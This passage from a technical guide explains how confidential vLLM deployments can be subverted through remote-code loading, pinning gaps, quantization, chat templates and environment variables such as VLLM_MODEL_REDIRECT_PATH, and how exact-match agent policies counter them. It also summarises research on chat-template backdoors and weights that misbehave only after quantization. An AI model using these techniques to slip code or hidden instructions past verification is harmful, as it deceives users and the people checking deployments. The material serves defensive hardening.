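The `--trust-remote-code` argument, which is off by default, decides whether the server may run these files. With the flag on, loading works like this:

1. vLLM reads `config.json` and finds the `AutoConfig` entry, which refers to the class `LargeConfig` in the file `configuration_large.py`.
2. Transformers gets that file from the model's directory or repository. An entry can also name a different repository, and then the file comes from there.
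3. Python imports the file. An import executes every statement at the top level of the file, so the publisher's code runs before anything creates a `LargeConfig` object.
4. If vLLM also needs the publisher's model class or tokenizer code, the same happens with those files.

With the flag off, step 2 should not happen. vLLM should use a class it already has or stop with an error.

The first import happens before vLLM loads any weights or receives a prompt. The code runs inside the vLLM process with all of that process's privileges, so it can read prompts, answers, decrypted weights and any passwords in the environment variables. Memory encryption keeps the host from reading this data from outside the guest, but it doesn't stop code inside the guest from sending the data out over the network.

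The agent policy doesn't stop this either. The import happens inside a process the agent has already started and involves no request to the agent, so the policy has no rule for it. The import also doesn't change the attestation evidence, which describes the guest at launch.

Other arguments load code without `--trust-remote-code`. Red Hat lists `--middleware`, which names a Python function or class to insert into the web server, where it can process every request. `--tool-parser-plugin` and `--reasoning-parser-plugin` load extra code for interpreting the model's output, and `--worker-cls` and `--logits-processors` name Python classes. The digest covers this code only if it is in the image, so someone reviewing the policy should treat any file that an argument refers to on a mounted volume as part of the program.

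### When the code ran with the flag off

An owner who leaves `--trust-remote-code` off expects vLLM to treat the model only as data. Three advisories published between December 2025 and the summer of 2026 showed that this expectation was wrong for several versions of vLLM.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) describes a flaw in vLLM's `Nemotron_Nano_VL_Config` class. When vLLM loaded a configuration of this class with an `auto_map` entry, it fetched and immediately ran the Python code the entry referred to, even if the caller had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to false. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless-looking repository and keep the malicious code in another one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and rates the attack as complex.

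OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), published in January and also known as CVE-2026-22807, describes a broader flaw. vLLM loaded `auto_map` code while working out which model to use, without checking the flag. This applied to local directories as well as hub repositories. The code ran before the server handled any requests, so the attacker needed no access to its API. According to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, the flaw affects versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0.

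Even with both flaws fixed, two model files still had `trust_remote_code=True` hardcoded. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* says these lines survived because the earlier patches had changed other code paths. A bug report from Red Hat (2026) identifies the files as `nemotron_vl.py` and `kimi_k25.py`, found in version 0.14.1, and says servers running the NemotronVL and KimiK25 models are particularly exposed. The entry for *CVE-2026-27893* in NVD, NIST's vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0 as affected.

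Version 0.18.0 is therefore the first with all three fixes, and 0.33.0 is a much later release. The pattern is still a reason for caution, because vLLM calls Transformers from many places and each call has to pass on the owner's choice. A single call that omits it, or replaces it with `True`, lets the code run. Kata's mem-agent flaw, a missing authorization check, had a similar cause.

These flaws are worse for the chat server than for an ordinary one. If its image contains vLLM 0.13 and the host can change files on the weights volume, the host can add a Python file and an `auto_map` entry to `/models/large`, then start the pod with argument list A. The image digest and command line still match, and the policy allows the container. vLLM then runs the host's code inside the guest, where it can read every prompt. OSV's severity score of 8.8 for CVE-2026-22807 partly reflects an assumption that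 someone other than the attacker must act, presumably by loading the malicious model. Here the host can do that itself, because it supplies the volume and starts the pods.

The image digest does help here, because it fixes the version of vLLM in the image. A verifier who knows that a digest belongs to an affected version can refuse it. But pinning the digest also keeps any vulnerabilities in that version. To install a fixed version, the owner has to generate a new policy with the new digest, publish the new initdata hash, and get verifiers to accept it and stop accepting the old one.

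### What an exact match catches

According to Edgeless Systems, Contrast's generated policies guarantee that a container's command and arguments are those in the owner's files. The last line of the chat server's policy rule makes the same check by comparing the two argument lists item by item, including their order and length. The agent therefore refuses the switch to list B, as well as any request in which the host has added `--trust-remote-code`, `--load-format=dummy` or an adapter, or has removed an argument so that vLLM would use a default.

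An exact comparison gives strong protection because it doesn't have to interpret the arguments. Looser rules lose much of that protection. A rule that only required the owner's arguments to be present would let the host add more. A rule that searched for forbidden arguments would have to cover every way of writing them. For example, vLLM accepts `-q` as well as `--quantization`, and it accepts settings with several fields either as a single piece of JSON or as separate arguments with dotted names. The search would also miss anything in a `--config` file.

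The agent will also refuse harmless changes, such as the same arguments in a different order, but an owner who generates the policy and the pod from the same file should rarely encounter this.

An owner who starts vLLM with `--config /config/serve.yaml` has approved only the path to the file. Any option not set on the command line then depends on what the file contains when vLLM reads it. Writing the options out in `args` is safer for a confidential server, even if the list is long.

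### Three ways to name the same model

Suppose the owner wants to serve one version of the large model and has also published it on the hub as `example-org/large`. The first argument could take three forms, and a policy can match each one exactly.

If the owner specifies the model by a hub name, such as `example-org/large`, vLLM loads the weights from the commit that the repository's main branch points to when the pod starts. If someone later uploads new weights to that branch and the host restarts the pod, vLLM loads the new ones, even though the image digest, the policy and the initdata hash are unchanged.

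Anyone who can upload to the repository can therefore change the model. The host can't rewrite the download if the guest has an authenticated connection to the real hub, though an environment variable can send vLLM to a different address. The host can still restart the pod as soon as a version it prefers appears, or delay a restart to keep an old one.

**A hub name with a commit.** The owner adds the full commit id:

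```yaml
args:
- example-org/large
- --revision=3a9e...
- --code-revision=3a9e...
- --tokenizer-revision=3a9e...
- --served-model-name=assistant
- --chat-template=/config/chat.jinja
```

Tuesday's upload now has no effect. If the publisher deletes the repository, a new pod with an empty cache fails to start, which is better than starting with other weights. The owner should set all three revisions, because Red Hat says that omitting one selects "the default version". A commit id pins files in only one repository, so if `auto_map` refers to code in a second repository, or `--tokenizer` names one, the first repository's commit id does not pin the files there.

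A commit id is a hash, but in normal use it doesn't protect the files the way an image digest does, because the hub's client doesn't recompute it from what it receives. The client asks for the files at a given commit and relies on the hub to send the right ones. If the files are already in the local cache, the client can use them without contacting the hub. Red Hat's example command mounts a directory from the host as the cache, which saves an ordinary server from downloading the model again after each restart. In a confidential guest, a cache that the host can write to lets the host choose the weights, whatever commit the owner specified.

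If the owner gives **a local path**, such as `/models/large` in list A, vLLM reads whatever is in that directory, and `--revision` has no effect. Edgeless Systems says that Contrast's policies don't check the integrity of any volume except the container's root filesystem. Who can change the files depends on how the volume reaches the guest.

| Model argument | What can change under the same policy | Who can change it |
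|---|---|---|
| `example-org/large` | The version at the head of the main branch | Anyone with upload rights, or the hub |
| `example-org/large` with a commit | The files sent or cached for that commit | The hub, or whoever can write to the cache |
| `/models/large` | Every file in the directory | Whoever controls the volume |

vLLM can also treat a hub name as a local path. `example-org/large` is a valid relative path, and vLLM checks for a local directory first. If a directory with that name exists under the server's working directory, vLLM loads the model from there and ignores both the hub and the commit. To exploit this, the host would have to place files at that location. A correct policy refuses mounts that the owner didn't list, but policies can contain errors, such as the faulty mount rules that Kata's maintainers disclosed in August.

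The owner can tie a local path to its contents by putting the weights in the image. The image digest then covers the weight files, the tokenizer, `config.json` and any Python code in the same directory, and the exact match makes vLLM use that directory. But a large model may add hundreds of gigabytes to the image, and the owner has to build a new image whenever the weights change.

The choice of argument also affects what a user can learn from the policy. If the policy contains a public repository and a commit, a user can download the same files, test the model and compare its answers with the server's. A path such as `/models/large` identifies nothing outside the guest, so the user can't tell which model it refers to, even if the owner is honest and the host has changed nothing.

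## Arguments that change the output of the same weights

Even if the owner has put the large model's weights in the image and the user has checked every file against a published hash, the server can answer differently from a test server that loads the same files. Settings outside the weight files affect how vLLM rounds the weights, builds the prompt, picks each token and interprets the output.

### Rounding the weights

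Publishers often store each weight in BF16, a number format that takes 16 bits. Quantization replaces the weights with coarser values that take 8 or 4 bits. In the simplest method, a program divides each weight by a step size, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores that number. With a step of 0.1, four weights change like this:

| Original weight | Stored number | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|
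| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 |

A model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give 0.29 and the rounded ones give 0.3, which hardly matters. If the inputs are 0, 1, 10 and 0, the original weights give 0.28 and the rounded ones give −0.1. The third weight was tiny, but a large input magnified its rounding error. Many such errors cancel out over thousands of weights, but not all.

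The purpose is to save memory. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB for its weights in BF16, so it needs at least two 80 GB GPUs. MXFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. If every weight used MXFP4, the same model would take about 37 GB and fit on one GPU.

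In vLLM, this takes one more argument. Call this list C:

```yaml
args:
- /models/large
- --served-model-name=assistant
- --chat-template=/config/chat.jinja
- --quantization=mxfp4
```

As with list B, an exact match in the agent policy stops the host from making this change but doesn't stop the owner.

### Which methods need only a flag

vLLM's *Online Quantization* describes schemes that convert a BF16 or FP16 model while loading it, without a converted copy of the model or any sample data. These are the main ones:

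| Value of `--quantization` | Bits per weight | Weights that share one scale |
|---|---|---|
| `fp8_per_tensor` | 8 | A whole weight matrix |
| `fp8_per_block` | 8 | A block of 128 × 128 |
| `mxfp8` | 8 | 32 weights |
| `mxfp4` | 4 | 32 weights |

The conversion happens in memory, so the files on disk still match their hashes. A related option, `--quantization-config`, can apply different schemes to different layers. For some formats, it can also requantize a model that is already quantized.

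Other quantization methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, require someone to convert the model beforehand and save new weight files. vLLM can also load models converted to the GGUF file format. A hash of the weight files would reveal these conversions, but the command line might not. According to Red Hat, if `--quantization` is missing, vLLM looks for a `quantization_config` entry in the model's `config.json`. A policy that doesn't mention quantization therefore doesn't prove that the server runs at full precision.

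The `--dtype` argument sets the number format to 16-bit or 32-bit. Its default, `auto`, keeps a BF16 model in BF16 but loads a 32-bit model as FP16. FP16 and BF16 take the same space, but FP16 has finer steps and BF16 covers a much larger range. Switching between them usually changes the output only slightly, though a BF16 model can occasionally produce values too large for FP16.

`--kv-cache-dtype` changes the precision of the KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed, without changing the weights. Setting it to `fp8` halves the cache of a 16-bit model but introduces small errors in how the model uses earlier parts of the conversation. The result depends on the scales used to convert the cached values. By default, vLLM takes these from the model's files and uses 1.0 if the files have none. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead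 describes calibrating the cache on 128 long transcripts of agents at work. It reports only marginal losses from the final quantization schemes, but someone who adds the flag to a model without scales has not done this calibration.

Activations, the values that pass between layers, have their own precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model with identical 4-bit weights. The model scored 91.7 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, with 16-bit activations and 88.7 with 4-bit activations. In vLLM, `mxfp4` can give either activation precision in ordinary layers, depending on the backend vLLM selects for the hardware, so even list C doesn't fully specify the arithmetic.

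### How much quantization changes

Going from 16 bits to 8 usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarizes work by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama-3.1 models and found FP8 effectively lossless, while the integer format INT8 lost 1–3%. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and found negligible losses with INT8 but substantial losses with INT4 for some models.

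At 4 bits the results vary more. *K2-Horizon* reports that converting to NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, led to a loss of 0.6 points for the 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The developers made those conversions themselves, presumably with care. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested an NVFP4 copy of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM. The copy lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 3.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

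Averages like these can hide changes in individual answers, which Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They tested two Cloudflare models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to decide whether an agent should call a tool. On 2,400 questions, FP8 changed 2.1% of the smaller model's choices and 1.6% of the larger one's. NVFP4 changed 5.8% and 5.7%. Restarting the server, switching engines, or changing the batch size or the GPU code never changed more than 0.92%, so quantization caused most of the difference.

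On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of the larger model answered only six fewer correctly than the original. But 436 of its answers were worse than the original's and nearly as many were better, so a business that relies on one of those 436 would get a worse answer even though average accuracy barely changed.

The losses can also occur mainly in one kind of task. *Compress and Forget* (2026) reports an overall loss of 1.1–2.4 points from a 4-bit method, concentrated in questions where the model has to recall one item among many similar ones. An agent working through a long history of near-identical records might have this problem.

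Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, can lose more accuracy. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-4B to 4 bits with a method much like the one in the four-weight example. Its score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, fell from 76.7% (23 of 30 questions) to 50% (15 of 30). With so few questions, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. With GPTQ, which chooses its rounding more carefully, the model still got 22 right.

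The larger Qwen3-30B kept its average score under plain rounding but wrote 43% more reasoning tokens. A client who pays by the token would pay more without getting better answers, even though the server needs less memory. For list C, plain rounding is a closer comparison than GPTQ because vLLM's `mxfp4` option doesn't use sample data either. The comparison is only approximate, since Lian and colleagues used a different 4-bit format with larger groups of weights.

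All of this assumes that the weights contain no hidden behavior, but security researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare weights that make a model behave normally at full precision and misbehave after quantization. This works because many different weights round to the same value. In the four-weight example, 0.04 and −0.04 both become 0, so an attacker can adjust the original weights to make the full-precision model look harmless without changing the rounded weights. Someone could test the published files thoroughly, confirm their hashes, and still activate the hidden behavior by adding `--quantization`.

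### Whether a client can detect a quantized copy

A client who sees only text has a hard time detecting 8-bit weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its FP8 and INT8 copies. Accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Earlier, a similar setup had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same family with about 80%. So a client is more likely to notice list B, with its smaller model, than an 8-bit version of list A.

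Running the same prompts on a trusted copy and comparing the text word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several providers, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copy. Different GPUs and software add numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the results, and a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

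Benchmarks need many questions. Suppose two servers each get about 86% right. For a gap of one percentage point to equal two standard errors, the client would have to ask each server about 9,600 independent questions:

n = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.005² ≈ 9,600

Comparing the answers question by question reduces this number, but a dishonest provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send them to the full model.

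Statistical tests on ordinary replies do somewhat better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares three such tests. None reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral models. The test it proposes did best in three of the other four cases, which included all the 4-bit copies.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, had more success by asking servers for random numbers and strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. They compared providers that claimed to offer the same model, flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed the deviations to quantization and GPU code. The test is very sensitive, but if nearly every pair differs, a difference alone doesn't show the client that a provider has cheated.

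In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) deal with this by deciding in advance which differences to tolerate. They audited real servers for two open models, using 200 requests and less than $0.16 in API charges per audit. Their test usually detected when a provider answered 10% of requests with another model. But servers that advertised 4-bit weights passed more than 98% of the audits that used short replies, partly because the test accepted 8-bit and 4-bit copies and so was not meant to catch quantization.

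Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible tokens, can reveal quantization more clearly than text. However, many providers don't return them in full, and Cai and colleagues found that they also shift slightly between GPUs and software versions. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check in which the server and the checker share the seed for random sampling. The checker can then test whether the trusted model would have picked these particular tokens, rather than whether they look typical of it.

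Cai and colleagues conclude that no text-based method is reliable against a determined provider and recommend trusted hardware. Such hardware helps here only if someone also checks the pod settings.

### Sampling defaults

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The server turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature,

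pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The effect grows with the length of the answer. If the scores stayed the same for ten steps, the server would have a 24% chance of picking the first token every time at temperature 0.5, but only a 2% chance at temperature 1.

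Other settings remove unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the server keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs for their probabilities to add up to at least 0.9. At temperature 1, the first two tokens are enough, so the third cannot appear. Penalties lower the scores of tokens the model has already used.

Many publishers put recommended values in a file called `generation_config.json`, next to the weights. vLLM works out the value of each setting from four places, and the later ones take priority:

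1. vLLM's built-in default
2. the model's `generation_config.json`
3. `--override-generation-config`, for example `{"temperature": 0.5}`
4. the client's request

Setting `--generation-config=vllm` skips the second step. Setting the option to a folder makes vLLM read the file from there instead, so the owner can replace the publisher's recommendations without changing the model's directory.

A client can protect itself from unexpected defaults by sending its own temperature, top-p and penalties with every request. However, Red Hat says that if the generation file contains `max_new_tokens`, that value becomes a server-wide limit on answer length, which a client can lower for its own requests but not raise.

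### The prompt the user never sees

A chat client sends a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. The chat template, a small program usually written in a language called Jinja, joins them into one string in roughly this way:

1. It writes a marker that shows whose message comes next.
2. It copies the message's text and writes a marker that ends it.
3. It repeats this for every message in the conversation.
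4. It writes the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there.

The template can do more than copy the client's messages into the prompt. It can add a sentence such as "Recommend the owner's products where possible" to the system message, drop an instruction that the client sent, or insert today's date. The client sees its own messages and the model's answer, but not the resulting prompt.

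Fogel and Vainshtein (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, show how an attacker can use a chat template to change a model's output without changing its weights. The template runs on every request, so it can check for a trigger phrase and add hidden instructions only when the phrase appears. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a simpler version that always adds an instruction to the system prompt.

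An instruction that is always present can be detected. In 79% of tests with short replies and 99% of tests with long ones, Mei and colleagues' audit flagged a server that openly added its own system prompt. A client can also check the prompt's token count, which vLLM returns with each answer. With the same tokenizer and the published template, the client can calculate the expected count, and an added sentence raises the count above it. Neither method is much use against an instruction that is added only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, because the audit would have to include that phrase.

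By default, vLLM rejects templates that clients send in requests, so a client can't replace a server template it doesn't trust. An option to publish the tokenizer's configuration, which may include the template, is also off by default. As with a `--config` file, the agent's exact match checks only the template's path.

### Limits and parsers

`--max-model-len` limits the combined length of the prompt and the answer, in tokens. If the owner leaves it out, vLLM uses the value in the model's configuration. A lower limit saves memory, so an owner may have a good reason to set one.

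With a context limit of 16,384 tokens, a 15,000-token prompt leaves the model 1,384 tokens for its answer. vLLM returns an error if the prompt alone exceeds the limit. A low limit can also make the model seem less capable. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B at full precision used an average of 21,307 reasoning tokens per AIME25 problem, so a limit of 16,384 would cut off many attempts before the model reached an answer.

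An agent, a program that lets a model take actions, depends on two more settings. The model requests an action by writing text in a format it learned in training, and `--tool-call-parser` selects the code that turns this text into a structured tool call. If the owner picks a parser for a different format, the request may stay in the reply text, and an agent that checks only the tool-call field will do nothing. `--reasoning-parser` selects the code that separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. A wrong choice can put reasoning in front of the answer or leave the answer field empty.

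Formatting failures can easily be mistaken for poor model ability. Lian and colleagues also tested Phi-4, another reasoning model, which scored 0% on a coding benchmark even at full precision because its output didn't fit the format the test program expected. *Inference for Reasoning Models* leaves out one result for a similar reason.

### Which settings matter most

The ranking below puts a setting higher if it can cause a larger change and if a client would find that change harder to notice. The order is a judgement and could differ for another workload.

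| Setting | What it can change | How a client might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The model's instructions on any request | A higher token count, or nothing until a trigger appears |
| 4-bit weights | About 6% of choices in one test, more on hard reasoning | Many test questions, or longer reasoning |
| Tool-call and reasoning parsers | Whether an agent can act | Missing or malformed calls, usually soon |
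| Context and output limits | Long tasks, but not short ones | Errors and cut-off answers |
| Sampling defaults | Variety and reliability | Repeated prompts, and the client can send its own values |
| 8-bit weights | About 2% of choices in the same test | Hardly at all from text |
| `--dtype` between 16-bit formats | Usually very little | Hardly at all |

The parser row applies only if the owner has chosen one of vLLM's own parsers. A plug-in with malicious code could quietly rewrite tool calls, so it would belong at the top of the table.

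### Ordinary operation or a different product

A server's answers shift slightly when it restarts or handles more requests at once, and no provider can reasonably promise to prevent this. Setting sampling defaults is also part of ordinary operation, as long as the client can override them.

Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed FP8 (8-bit) copy of the weights as a substitution, while Mei and colleagues accept FP8 as one way an honest provider may serve a model. The sensible test is whether the provider serves the precision it advertised. Providers openly list the precision of many of the servers in Mei and colleagues' audit, so disclosure is practical. A provider that advertises the original BF16 model but runs list C is selling a different product, even if most customers never notice.

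The same test applies to the other settings. A 16,384-token limit is fine if the provider states it, but misleading if the provider advertises the model's full context. Although added instructions are common in finished chat products, a customer who pays for direct access to a named model would not expect hidden ones. Ignoring a value that the client sent is harder to excuse. Six of the 36 servers that Mei and colleagues probed appeared to ignore the requested temperature.

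## Environment variables

A process also receives environment variables, which are names with text values, when it starts. vLLM's *Environment Variables* lists more than 200 that the server reads, and the libraries it depends on read others. Some of these variables can make vLLM load different weights or run a different web server without changing the command line the owner approved.

### Where the variables come from

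Suppose the owner adds this to the vLLM container in the example pod:

```yaml
envFrom:
- configMapRef:
    name: server-settings
env:
- name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE
  value: "1"
- name: HF_TOKEN
  valueFrom:
    secretKeyRef:
      name: hub
      key: token
- name: POD_IP
  valueFrom:
    fieldRef:
      fieldPath: status.podIP
```

`env` defines environment variables one at a time, from literal text, from a single key in a ConfigMap or Secret, or, through the downward API, from a fact about the pod such as its IP address. `envFrom` turns every key in a ConfigMap or Secret into a variable. The image also defines variables, and the kubelet adds several for each service, a Kubernetes object that gives a group of pods a stable address.

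If two sources set the same name, the one further down this list wins:

1. the image's configuration
2. the variables for services
3. `envFrom`, where a later ConfigMap or Secret overrides an earlier one
4. `env`, where a later entry overrides an earlier one

For example, two variables might get their values like this:

| Variable | Image | ConfigMap | `env` | Value the process gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
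| `HF_HOME` | `/opt/hf` | `/models/hf` | not set | `/models/hf` |
| `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` | not set | `0` | `1` | `1` |

The image digest covers the value `/opt/hf`, but the process never receives that value. `envFrom` also makes a pod specification harder to review, because the specification then doesn't list the variables' names. Anyone who can edit the ConfigMap can add a variable that appears in neither the image nor the pod specification.

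An honest host follows this order. A dishonest one can have the shim send the agent any variables it likes.

### Library and module search paths

Programs load much of their code from shared libraries, which are files of compiled code. The dynamic loader finds these files, and `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` sets which directories it searches first. `LD_PRELOAD` lists libraries to load before all others, and `PYTHONPATH` adds directories to the search for Python modules. If one of these variables points to a mounted volume, a file on the volume can replace one from the image when the program runs. The image digest still matches because the original file remains in the image, unused.

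The host needs both the variable and a suitable file inside the guest. The chat server's weights volume could hold the file, so the policy has to refuse the host's version of the variable. It has to do this by fixing the value rather than banning the names, because images built for NVIDIA GPUs often set `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` themselves.

vLLM has more specific variables with a similar effect. `VLLM_NCCL_SO_PATH` gives the location of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and `VLLM_CUDART_SO_PATH` does the same for part of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software.

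### Where Hugging Face's libraries get the model

`HF_ENDPOINT` sets the address of the hub. If the host points it to its own server, that server can answer a request for commit `3a9e...` with any weights, because the client doesn't check the files against the commit id. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the host's server can have a valid certificate for its own address.

`HF_HOME` and `HF_HUB_CACHE` set the location of the local cache. `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` makes the client use only that cache and never contact the hub. This protects a server whose image already contains the right model, because a later upload to the hub can't change what it loads. But if the host can also move the cache to a volume it controls, it can use offline mode to ensure that vLLM loads the copy on that volume.

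### Variables that vLLM reads itself

These are the ones most likely to change what the chat server runs or reveals:

| Variable | Effect |
|---|---|
| `VLLM_MODEL_REDIRECT_PATH` | Names a file that maps hub names to local folders |
| `VLLM_USE_MODELSCOPE` | Loads models from ModelScope, another hub |
| `VLLM_PLUGINS` | Selects which installed plug-ins to load |
| `VLLM_USE_RUST_FRONTEND`, `VLLM_RUST_FRONTEND_PATH` | Replace the Python web server with another program |
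| `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` | Lets the running server load and unload adapters |
| `VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_CACHE_DIR`, `VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_HF_REPO_LIST` | Say where to look for unknown adapters |
| `VLLM_CONFIG_ROOT`, `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT` | Set the configuration and cache directories |
| `VLLM_DISABLED_KERNELS` | Excludes some GPU routines for quantized layers |
| `VLLM_DEBUG_LOG_API_SERVER_RESPONSE` | Writes the server's responses to its log |

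`VLLM_MODEL_REDIRECT_PATH` gets around the exact match on arguments most directly. Suppose the command line says `vllm serve example-org/large` and the variable points to a file with this content:

```json
{"example-org/large": "/models/small"}
```

The agent sees the approved command line, and vLLM loads the small model from the volume.

The two Rust variables replace a whole program. If `VLLM_RUST_FRONTEND_PATH` is `auto`, vLLM uses the web server included in its package. With any other value, vLLM runs the file at that path, and that program handles every prompt and answer.

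If the owner or host has set the adapter variables to allow runtime updates and enable the plug-ins, a request for an unknown adapter can make vLLM look for it in the given folder or download it from the listed repositories. The models available then depend on what the folder or repositories contain when the request arrives, which may be long after the pod started.

The cache directory can contain compiled versions of the model's code, so someone who controls the directory may be able to supply code as well as data. Disabling a GPU routine is much less serious and usually causes only tiny numerical differences. Setting `VLLM_MARLIN_INPUT_DTYPE` matters more, because it can reduce activations to 8 bits in one family of routines without any change to the `--quantization` argument.

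`VLLM_TEST_FORCE_LOAD_FORMAT` probably affects only vLLM's tests, though it sounds as dangerous as any of these. Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Environment variables* says it "forces a specific load format". Its default is `dummy`, which means random weights, but ordinary servers clearly don't start with random weights when the variable is unset. A policy should refuse it anyway.

### Names that change between releases

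Red Hat's list still includes `VLLM_ATTENTION_BACKEND` and `VLLM_USE_V1`, which are missing from vLLM's newer list. Red Hat's *Release notes* say the `--attention-backend` argument has replaced `VLLM_ATTENTION_BACKEND`. An owner who copies an old variable name into a pod may think the setting is active when vLLM ignores it.

A list of forbidden variables can miss names added in later versions. An older edition of vLLM's *Environment Variables* includes the variable for a local adapter folder but not the one for remote adapter repositories. After an upgrade, a list of forbidden names based on that edition would not block the new variable, but a list of permitted names would.

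Even the newer list may not match the latest release, 0.33.0, because it includes a variable that vLLM planned to remove in version 0.25. An owner should check names against the vLLM version in the image, which may be much older than the latest release. For example, Red Hat's AI Inference 3.4.0 packages vLLM 0.18.0, according to the company's *Chapter 3. Version 3.4.0 release notes*.

Checking only names that start with `VLLM_` would also miss variables such as `S3_ENDPOINT_URL`, which vLLM reads to get the address of a storage service that can supply the weights.

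### A service named vllm

Both vLLM and Red Hat warn Kubernetes users not to name a service `vllm`. Kubernetes puts the service's name in capitals at the start of each variable it creates. A service with that name might produce these:

```text
VLLM_SERVICE_HOST=10.96.0.15
VLLM_SERVICE_PORT=8000
VLLM_PORT=tcp://10.96.0.15:8000
```

vLLM already uses `VLLM_PORT` for its internal communication and expects a number, so the address makes it fail with an error. A service named `vllm-dp-master` would cause a similar conflict with `VLLM_DP_MASTER_PORT`.

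This can happen by accident, and the person who creates the service doesn't need permission to edit the pod. An owner can avoid it by choosing another name or by setting `enableServiceLinks: false` in the pod specification, which removes the variables for all services except the Kubernetes API. A dishonest host can ignore that setting, so the policy must also reject the unwanted variables.

### Images that turn variables into arguments

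Runpod, a company that rents out GPUs, publishes an image that starts vLLM with settings from environment variables. Any variable with the name of a `vllm serve` argument, written in capitals with underscores, becomes that argument. For example, `MAX_MODEL_LEN=4096` becomes `--max-model-len 4096`. The image also appends the contents of `VLLM_EXTRA_ARGS` to the command line, where they override every earlier setting.

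Some images have a start script that builds the vLLM command line from environment variables, which is convenient for customers who don't want to build their own image. The script runs inside the guest, after the agent has checked the request. The command the agent checks only starts the script, and it is the same for every model. Adding `QUANTIZATION=mxfp4` to the environment would have the same effect as changing list A to list C, but an exact match on the arguments wouldn't detect it.

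AWS Labs' *vLLM Environment Variables* describes a similar arrangement in LISA Serve, which runs models on Amazon's container service. One of its settings, `VLLM_TENSOR_PARALLEL_SIZE`, splits a model across several GPUs. The name looks like one of vLLM's own variables but isn't on vLLM's list, so LISA presumably translates it into an argument. Anyone reviewing a policy for an image like this has to read the start script as well as vLLM's documentation.

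### How a generated policy checks variables

The simplified policy for the chat server checks the image and arguments but ignores environment variables, so it would accept every change described so far. genpolicy's rules check them, mostly against exact values from the image and the YAML files. genpolicy can't predict a service's address or the pod's IP address, so the rules match those against patterns.

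A small version of this check needs two more fields in the data for the vLLM container:

```rego
"env": [
  "PATH=/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin",
  "HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1",
  "VLLM_PLUGINS="
],
"env_patterns": [
  "^[A-Z0-9_]+_SERVICE_HOST=[0-9.]+$",
  "^POD_IP=[0-9.]+$"
]
```

Two rules then define which variables are acceptable:

```rego
allowed_variable(c, v) if v in c.env

allowed_variable(c, v) if {
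  some pattern in c.env_patterns
  regex.match(pattern, v)
}
```

Finally, `CreateContainerRequest` needs one more condition, which applies the test to every variable in the request:

```rego
every v in input.OCI.Process.Env {
  allowed_variable(c, v)
}
```

With this policy, the agent treats the host's changes as follows:

| Change by the host | Result |
|---|---|
| Sends `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=0` | Refused, because the value differs |
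| Adds `HF_ENDPOINT=https://hub.example` | Refused, because nothing in the policy matches |
| Adds `FILTER_SERVICE_HOST=10.0.0.7` | Accepted, because it fits a pattern |
| Leaves out `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` | Accepted, because the rule never looks for it |

Microsoft and Edgeless Systems both say their generated policies reject unexpected variables. Such a policy would therefore stop the host from adding `QUANTIZATION=mxfp4` or `VLLM_EXTRA_ARGS` to a container running Runpod's image.

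### Variables the host leaves out

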